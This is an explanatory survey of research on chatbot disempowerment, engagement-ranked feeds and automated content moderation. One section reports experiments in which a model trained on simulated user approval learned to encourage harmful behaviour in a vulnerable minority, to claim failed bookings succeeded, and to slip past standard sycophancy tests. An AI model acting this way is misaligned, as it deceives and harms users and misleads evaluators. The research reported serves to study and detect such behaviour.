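*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Real users, unlike simulated ones, can show what happens when people bring their own problems to a chatbot. The paper studied disempowerment, which it defines as a person having false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. Disempowerment overlaps with manipulation, but a chatbot can also disempower someone without manipulating them, by agreeing to everything they ask.

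A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe. The rates in the table are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
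| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude as a matter of course | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, which users sent and later regretted.

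A rare event can still affect many people. The rate for severely distorted beliefs is 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues apply it to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

Over a year, that would be about 28 million conversations, though one distressed user might account for dozens of them. The rate comes from Claude and may not apply to other chatbots, which have different users and training.

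Small errors by the judge also matter more when severe conversations are this rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day, or two-thirds of the 76,000. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test of accuracy, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

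The method also misses some cases, because the first filter dropped about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Those figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

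The researchers analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

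The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people were using and rating it.

### How approval can teach a model to manipulate

These ratings matter because developers often train models on human approval, which can reward flattering or misleading people as well as helping them.

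A chatbot can even get more approval by treating users differently. Suppose that 98 out of 100 users approve only of good advice, while two approve only if the chatbot encourages their drug use. It would get 98 approvals by giving everyone good advice and two by encouraging everyone to use drugs. If it can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it wants, it gets all 100.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn manipulative tactics in training. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on approval from simulated users. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who would reward it for doing so, whom it identified from details of their background. It still gave the other users appropriate advice.

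In another test, the model had to book tickets with a tool that didn't work. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

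Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. This is a serious weakness of benchmarks that use general prompts, because a model that manipulates only certain people may behave well unless the prompts include details that identify such people.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The experiment shows that such feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users give it. The thumbs-up data from Claude provide some evidence on this, since real users rated potentially disempowering conversations highly.

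Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen as the number of candidates grew, but it hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it neither pushed Claude towards disempowering answers nor steered it away from them.

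Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Training models on human approval therefore doesn't have to make them steadily more manipulative, at least when developers also train against sycophancy.

### Is sycophancy manipulation?

Many of these labels can cover harmless behaviour. In one DarkBench prompt, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks for some encouraging words. A warm answer, which most people would call kind, could count as "user retention" because the judge is instructed to check whether the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship. A model that agrees with a false claim may lack the correct information, and writing an essay in favour of starvation diets on request is dangerous but doesn't manipulate the person who asked for it.

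Anthropic similarly says of its own data that users "are not being passively manipulated". They ask Claude what to do or whether they are wrong, and Claude tells them.

The objection holds for warmth and is a good reason not to call DarkBench's 48% a rate of manipulation. It is weaker when a study also records what the user wanted or what was true. For example, a companion that begs someone to stay is working against that person's stated wish to leave, and the seller who understated a car's mileage by 60,000 km gave the buyer a false belief.

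Sycophancy is harder to classify. It often has at least two of the four features that Carroll and colleagues proposed, because training on approval creates an incentive to agree, and users may not realise that this is why the chatbot agrees with them. Whether it causes harm depends on the case, and intent is difficult to establish. Users who ask for an opinion also haven't agreed to be misled. Some of the users whose delusions Claude confirmed had asked it whether they were crazy, so they presumably wanted to be told if the answer was yes.

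To test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, researchers can change only what the user believes. If the model tells a believer that a government plot is real and tells a sceptic that it is not, at least one of the answers depended on the user's belief.

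## Do recommendation feeds change their users' views and habits?

Social media feeds rank posts mostly by learning from what users do, such as which posts they click on and how long they watch a video. Experiments show that this kind of ranking changes what people see and how long they stay on the platform. Effects on political views are harder to detect, and those that researchers have found are small.

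### How a feed ranks posts

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would retweet it, reply, or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A simple way to combine such predictions is to give each action a weight and add up the results:

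score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected points, where a like is worth 1 point and a reply, whether angry or friendly, is worth 10. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An inflammatory political post with a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85, so it appears above the photo.

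A system rewarded for engagement over a long period has an incentive to change its users, as in Carroll and colleagues' diagram, and it could gain by making them more predictable. For example, a user with wide interests might click on 10% of what she sees because her mood is hard to guess, while a user who reliably clicks on attacks on one political party might click on 20%. Over a year, the system would get more clicks if months of partisan posts made the first user more like the second, though it may never learn to do this. The field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X did not measure whether users became easier to predict.

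### Seeing, doing and believing

The claim that feeds change people can mean that feeds change what people see, do on the platform, or believe. Evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

In its best-known experiment, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another for a week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported that the 689,003 users' own posts shifted in the same direction as their feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations.

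Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions had spread through the network, but they measured emotion by counting words, and people may have matched their friends' tone without feeling any different. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people do than about how they feel. It is also remembered because the researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal later acknowledged that people had questioned this.

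### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, around the 2020 US presidential election. All participants had consented.

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. The Center for Social Media and Politics reported the results in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Participants who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the first group. Some people in the chronological group used TikTok and YouTube more instead, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research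 Studies* (2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content. Participants' political views did not detectably change.

Three other experiments had similar results. In one, about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). This cut the political news in their feeds by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but did not change their political attitudes. In an experiment with 23,377 people, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group, and none of eight measures of political attitudes changed. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan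 and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reported that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect either, even on people who had seen many of them before.

### Three experiments that found effects

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, without the platform's help. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of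 them for others. The control groups' feeds stayed the same.

A week later, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 points warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder. The extra hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

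Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

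Turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. People who switched to it were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because more people had started on the algorithmic feed (3,759) than on the chronological one (1,206).

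The longest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to apply one of five alternative rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning and demoted insulting or outraged posts. Another added articles from 95 news sources across the political spectrum. Across all five rankings, affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other, fell by 0.027 standard deviations among the 9,386 participants. Part of that fall came from participants feeling cooler towards their own party.

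### Why do the results differ?

| Change to the feed | Platform and year | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | None detected |
| Hostile posts moved down | X, 2024 | 1 week | 2.1 points warmer to the other party |
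| Algorithm turned on | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Algorithm turned off | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Five alternative rankings | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Up to 6 months | 0.027 SD less polarised |

One week produced an effect on X, while three months produced none on Facebook, so the length of the experiment does not explain the difference. How long people had used the feed beforehand may matter more. Many of the Facebook users had been exposed to the algorithm for years before researchers removed it.

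The findings may conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in their Facebook experiment, but Stray and colleagues found an effect less than a quarter of that size, which the Facebook experiment could easily have missed.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political content made up 13.5% of Facebook feeds and 5.3% of Instagram feeds in the 2020 study, whereas Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts in their participants' X feeds as political. A change in ranking has fewer political posts to affect on a platform where most posts are about family and hobbies.

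What replaced the original posts also matters. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of them, such as more untrustworthy content and less incivility, may cancel out. When Nyhan and colleagues removed like-minded posts, most of the space went to politically neutral sources, so people saw only slightly more from the other side. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to increase hostility, which gave them a better chance of finding an effect.

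The studies also differed in which attitudes they measured. X's own algorithm changed opinions on current events, but not which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties are too rigid to change much in a few weeks, though the re-ranking experiment did change feelings towards the other party.

The researchers' main explanation for the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off is that people keep following the accounts they discover. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed posts from political activists 27% more often and posts from news organisations 58% less often. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had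 never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still sees posts from the accounts it led them to follow, which could also explain why the chronological feed had no effect on Facebook.

This explanation is persuasive but incomplete, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The two effects were measured in different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently to the same posts. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but these did not include, for example, how much people wanted to control what they saw.

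### What people click on and what they say they want

Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. If the two always matched, it would be hard to call engagement ranking manipulative.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown users with the newest tweets from accounts those users followed. They collected the first ten tweets from each list for each of 806 users, and asked the user about every tweet without saying which list it came from. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24), and left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

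When a feed differs from what its users asked for, researchers can use what they asked for as the baseline that definitions of harm need. Engagement ranking looks manipulative on Klenk's account even when there is no such difference, because the system selects whatever gets a response. On the hidden-influence account, whether the ranking is manipulative depends on how well users understand it.

Stated preferences are an imperfect standard. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers listed with the articles they clicked on. The category they clicked on most was among their listed interests 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% by chance. But on average, only about 23% of the categories that a reader either listed or clicked on were in both sets. A reader who lists politics and science may still be glad to read about a local football match, so clicks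 outside the listed interests aren't necessarily mistakes.

When asked what news they prefer, people may also describe the reader they would like to be. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable posts. The participants blamed the ranking, and when they designed a feed for an imaginary user, they chose more reliable sources. The interviews help to explain the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with, but they can't show how common it is, because the study excluded people without this gap.

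A mismatch between what users click on and what they say they want is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish manipulation. The case for manipulation is much stronger if users have told a platform they don't want a certain kind of post and it keeps showing them those posts because they still click. Language models make such requests easier to collect because users can describe what they want in ordinary words, but *Compass* (2026) notes that people still find it hard to express their preferences accurately.

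### Do feeds only serve demand?

Platforms can reply that people choose whom to follow and what to click, and that a feed only helps them find what they want. Some evidence supports this. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had earlier feared that the site's recommendations were leading viewers there. People also spend less time on chronological feeds than on ranked ones, which suggests that they get some benefit from the ranking.

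Milli and colleagues' audit was designed to test this defence. It compared the algorithm's choices with recent tweets from the accounts users followed, so the comparison reflected their own choice of whom to follow. Users could still want the angriest posts from those accounts and have no way to ask for them, so the researchers also asked them about individual tweets. For political tweets at least, their answers did not support the defence.

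The experiment on X raises the possibility that the algorithm influences whom people follow. If it does, the list of accounts they follow is partly a product of the feed, and a platform can't treat it as independent evidence of what users want.

A feed designed to improve society may not please its users. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings slightly worsened people's reported experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of the versions that added news or challenged political stereotypes. The alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day but increased it on X by about 19 seconds, so a less divisive feed need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform. On Susser and colleagues' account, a platform that secretly used such a ranking to make people like their opponents more would still be manipulating them.

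Stray and colleagues' rankings had a visible target, but the study's design could not measure how writers would respond. If a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, politicians and journalists might post less of it, and the effect on users could be larger than any experiment on individual feeds would show.

### Who controls the evidence?

Only the platforms can change the feed for everyone, including on phones, and see everything that happens next. Meta gave the academics in the 2020 study unusual access and could not block results. The academics had the final say over the analysis and took no payment. But Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer reports. Wagner also called the studies rigorous.

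The algorithm also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. This weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from untrustworthy content, and the changes could have affected other results.

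Independent researchers don't need a company's cooperation, but they have less control over feeds and less access to data. Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, where most people use social media, and they can generally only rearrange or add to the posts that the platform sends. Gauthier and colleagues had to take most participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. By 2024, X and Reddit had restricted researchers' access to data, and the Facebook dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used had not been updated since 2022. Academics publicly register their plans before experiments like these, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed for the duration of the study.

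## When is the automated removal of posts censorship, and how is it counted?

Besides ranking a post low in a feed, platforms can hide it, delete it or suspend its author, and software now makes many of these decisions. In the second half of 2025, the eight largest social media platforms in the EU sent 630 million records of moderation decisions to a public database (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). A count of removals includes both the removal of fake investment adverts, which few people would call censorship, and the removal of posts that criticise a government, which many would.

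### What counts as censorship?

Pan and Xu define censorship narrowly, as only those restrictions that a government requires. Under a wider definition, any gatekeeper with enough power over what people say or read can censor them, including a social media company acting for its own reasons.

The argument for the wide sense is that an author banned by a dominant platform may lose most of their audience, whoever made the decision. But the wide sense also covers spam filtering, without which most platforms would be unusable. Anyone who adopts it therefore needs a further test to separate objectionable removals from the rest.

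The count depends heavily on the definition. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. On the narrow definition, hardly any of these decisions seem to be censorship. This supports the Commission's reply to American critics of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* quotes the Commission as saying that the act "is not a censorship tool".

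However, the 99% figure makes company rules look more separate from the law than they are. Trujillo and colleagues found that when content breaks both the law and the platform's rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest report it as a breach of their own rules. Snapchat, the only platform that systematically marked this overlap, found it in 28.9% of cases. Police and officials can also ask a platform to remove something under its own terms. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has said transparency reports often underrepresent dealings with law enforcement.

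International human rights law provides a test for restrictions by states. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

1. **A basis in law.** The law must be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. **A legitimate aim.** The covenant lists the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals.
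3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be needed for that aim and go no further than the aim requires.

A law against inciting violence could meet all three conditions. If a government responded to a riot by ordering platforms to delete every post that names the city, the order would have a legitimate aim and might have a basis in law, but it would fail the third condition because it would also remove news reports and messages from people looking for relatives. Automated filters often remove too much in the same way, because matching words or images is easier than identifying a post's purpose. The covenant binds states, not companies, so it applies only by analogy when a platform acts on its own initiative.

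Censorship does not require deleting anything. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three methods that the Chinese government uses. Fear deters people from speaking or reading through the threat of punishment. Friction makes information slower or harder to find, for example by blocking a website that people can still reach with special software. Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. Removal is only one form of friction, and a government that relied on fear and flooding could have no removals to count.

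### Posting test messages

Researchers can study deletion by collecting published posts and checking later which have disappeared, but this method misses any post that a filter stopped before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, avoided the problem by writing the posts themselves.

Researchers opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts between April and July 2013. Some posts concerned events with the potential for collective action, such as a village protest over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. Others concerned government policies that people were discussing but not protesting, such as a rental tax. For each event, some posts supported the government and others criticised it.

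The researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts. The posts in each comparison used the same keywords and came from the same writers, so neither could explain a difference in censorship. The researchers then recorded whether the site published each post immediately, held it for review or blocked the account, and used computers inside and outside China to check whether published posts stayed up.

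Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticising the government made no clear difference, even in posts that named leaders. Censors also removed pro-government posts about protests. Someone who saw plenty of criticism on these sites might therefore have wrongly concluded that censorship was light.

Automated review affected many posts but was poorly targeted. Sites held 40% of the team's posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared, which is about a quarter of all the posts submitted. Yet automated review explained almost none of the difference in how often protest posts and other posts were censored. Keyword matching caught many irrelevant posts, and human censors later selected posts for removal more precisely.

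King and colleagues also set up their own Chinese social media site to learn how the software worked. The software company's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and the researchers used this ratio to estimate that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. Language models could do some of this work more cheaply, because they can often tell a post about a protest from one that only uses similar words.

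There is some evidence that censors are trying to use language models to flag posts. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of about 133,000 examples for a language model that flags content sensitive to the Chinese government, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. The dataset's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a phrase that usually refers to propaganda and censorship in China. But the leak did not show who built the system, how many posts it had flagged, or whether anyone had removed them.

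### Sending samples through WeChat

Private messages are harder to study because only the sender and the recipients can tell whether one arrived. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, controlled both ends of the conversation. It registered four WeChat accounts, two with phone numbers from mainland China, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number. It then sent 26,821 keywords that other Chinese apps had blocked.

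The researchers pasted a few hundred keywords into a group chat message. If the message did not arrive, they split the list in half and sent each half separately, repeating this until they found the cause. Finding a single blocked term among 400 keywords takes about nine rounds.

Sometimes both halves of a blocked message went through, because WeChat was blocking a combination of words. For instance, it blocked a message that contained "six four" (the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown), "student" and "democracy movement", though each term could pass alone. A message about a student's birthday on 4 June and a book about democracy movements would have triggered the filter. Blocking such messages seems hard to justify as proportionate. The legal basis is also doubtful under the Article 19 test, since the official list of prohibited topics includes vague items such as "disrupting social order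 and stability". China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

In June 2016, WeChat blocked only two of the 26,821 keywords tested in one-to-one chats, both of them ways of writing the name of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. By August it blocked neither. The filter blocked more terms in group chats, where a message can reach up to 500 people. It applied only to accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, including when their owners were abroad, and notified neither the sender nor the recipient.

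This method can find only terms that the researchers think to test. The list of blocked terms also changes with the news, so the 2016 results are a poor guide to what WeChat blocks now. Citizen Lab's *Remembering Liu Xiaobo* found that after Liu died in 2017, his name alone was enough to block a message. WeChat also filters images. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) found that the filter on WeChat Moments, where users share photos with friends, could recognise a banned image even after some alterations.

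Surveillance can supply the material for such filters. Citizen Lab later found that WeChat monitored what foreign accounts sent and used it to build up its censorship of Chinese accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat surveils international accounts to decide what to censor for Chinese users*. Older filtering methods are also still used in services built on language models. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, found them in five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025.

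### Has a platform hidden a post?

A platform can also leave a post online but make it hard to find, which users call a shadow ban. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) reports four types: the platform shows the post only to its author, drops it from search results, drops it from search suggestions, or ranks it lower. An author can check for the first two with a second account. Lower ranking is much harder to detect, because an unpopular post and a demoted one both get few views.

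Platforms usually reduce a post's visibility without telling its author or anyone else, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026). In Roberts's terms, this silent demotion creates friction but not fear. The paper describes a study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, which found that Facebook users became less likely to post similar comments after the platform removed one of their comments and notified them. Quietly filtering a comment from view had no significant effect on the user who posted it.

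Researchers often look for demotion by comparing how many views different groups get. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how easily this comparison can go wrong. In April 2026, they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three American and international controversies, and divided the views by each account's follower count.

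When the researchers compared accounts, they found no significant difference in reach on any topic. When they treated every hourly count as a separate observation, the difference between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos was significant, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But a video's views at 3 p.m. are nearly the same as its views at 2 p.m., so a hundred counts of one video provide hardly more information than one. Videos from the same account also resemble each other, so they are not independent observations either.

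When the political labels were shuffled at random, which removes any real effect, the hourly method still found a significant difference 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the account method. An advocacy group that used the hourly method could therefore report a shadow ban on almost any topic, even if none existed.

The account comparison is better, but it included so few accounts that it could have missed a fairly large effect. For Trump and for Israel and Palestine, it could rule out only differences larger than about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every account on one side has greater reach than every account on the other. At 0.5, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account about three times out of four.

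Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos also earned more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay think this fits an enthusiastic audience better than suppression. It could also be a reason to suspect suppression, because we might expect a feed that rewards engagement to show such videos to more people. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that higher engagement does not rule out suppression, and that only the platform's internal records could separate its ranking decisions from the audience's behaviour.

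Larger studies have also found less shadow banning than users suspect. Ibrahim and Girmay cite repeated tests of roughly 25,000 American Twitter accounts, in which shadow bans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. Researchers can also create their own test accounts, but platforms may ban those accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned test accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not run its audit there.

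### What platforms disclose

Since September 2023, the EU has required large platforms to submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database each time they restrict content or an account. Each statement includes the type of restriction, the reason and whether software made the decision, but not the post itself. Platforms must also publish summary reports, which have had to follow a common template since July 2025.

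The two sources should largely agree. Trujillo and colleagues compared how they recorded actions that platforms took on their own initiative, under their own terms, in the second half of 2025. The YouTube figures exclude adverts.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | 172 million |
| Instagram | 53 million | 56 million |
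| Pinterest | 169 million | 184 million |
| TikTok | 169 million | 259 million |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 30 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 20 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4 million |
| X | None | 21 million |

YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many actions as the database does. Some of these gaps may come from different ways of counting, and the data don't show which source is more accurate. A researcher who used only the database would conclude that YouTube moderates far less than Pinterest, when the true difference may be much smaller.

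It is also unclear how much of this moderation is automated. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million records and found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. But Facebook and Instagram mark no decision in the database as fully automated, even though their reports describe extensive automation.

X's records are even less plausible. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Transparency Falls Short* that X described 99% of its decisions as purely manual, yet dated them to the day the content appeared. TikTok submitted about 12,000 records that dated the moderation of a post before its creation.

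Tessa and colleagues examined whether platforms changed their moderation around the June 2024 European elections. In 1.58 billion moderation records from March to October 2024, they found no meaningful change, apart from a burst in September when LinkedIn acted against comments it labelled as election misinformation. The platforms had claimed in their risk reports to be taking special measures. They may have done less than they claimed, or the records may be too vague to show it. On average, platforms attributed about 41% of decisions to "scope of platform service", a category that can cover anything from nudity to the wrong language.

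The new reports also include three measures of how well automated moderation works. Accuracy is the share of all the system's decisions that were correct. Precision is the share of its removals that were correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts it caught. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%. Accuracy can round to 100% even when the system misses nearly half of the rule-breaking posts, because most posts break no rules.

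Precision is the most useful of the three for studying wrongful removals, but even high precision can mean many mistakes. If a precision of 96% applied to all 172 million actions in Facebook's report, about 7 million of them would have been wrong in six months.

### Why removal counts mislead

Removal counts provide little information. Suppose two platforms each report that they removed 1 million posts last month and restored 10,000 after appeals. Independent reviewers then check a random sample of 1,000 removals from each platform.

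| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Posts restored after appeal | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals in the sample | 20 | 200 |
| Estimated wrongful removals | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Total posts submitted | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Share of all posts wrongly removed | 0.002% | 0.4% |

Platform B wrongly removes ten times as many posts as Platform A. Both have the same number of successful appeals, however, because half of A's wronged users appeal and win, compared with one in 20 of B's, where the appeal form is hard to find. B is also much smaller, so a post on B is 200 times as likely to be wrongly removed. Calculating that likelihood requires the total number of posts on each platform, which removal reports often omit. Outside researchers usually can't review the removed posts either, since the EU database does not contain them.

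Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If the reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong by the platform's own standard. If the platform had promised an error rate of no more than 3%, it would have broken that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes. The minimum holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because wrongful removals that nobody appealed can only add to the total.

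EU law does not require platforms to promise any error rate. It also does not define "accuracy", so a platform could calculate it from the outcomes of appeals and then improve its score by granting fewer of them.

The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Here too, the 30% is not the error rate for all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. The eight largest platforms recorded more than 2.2 billion decisions in 14 months of that period, so the reversals amount to less than 2.5% of all decisions. The error rate could be much higher than that, since many people never appeal.

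Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. But they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, and their decisions are not binding, as Courthouse News points out.

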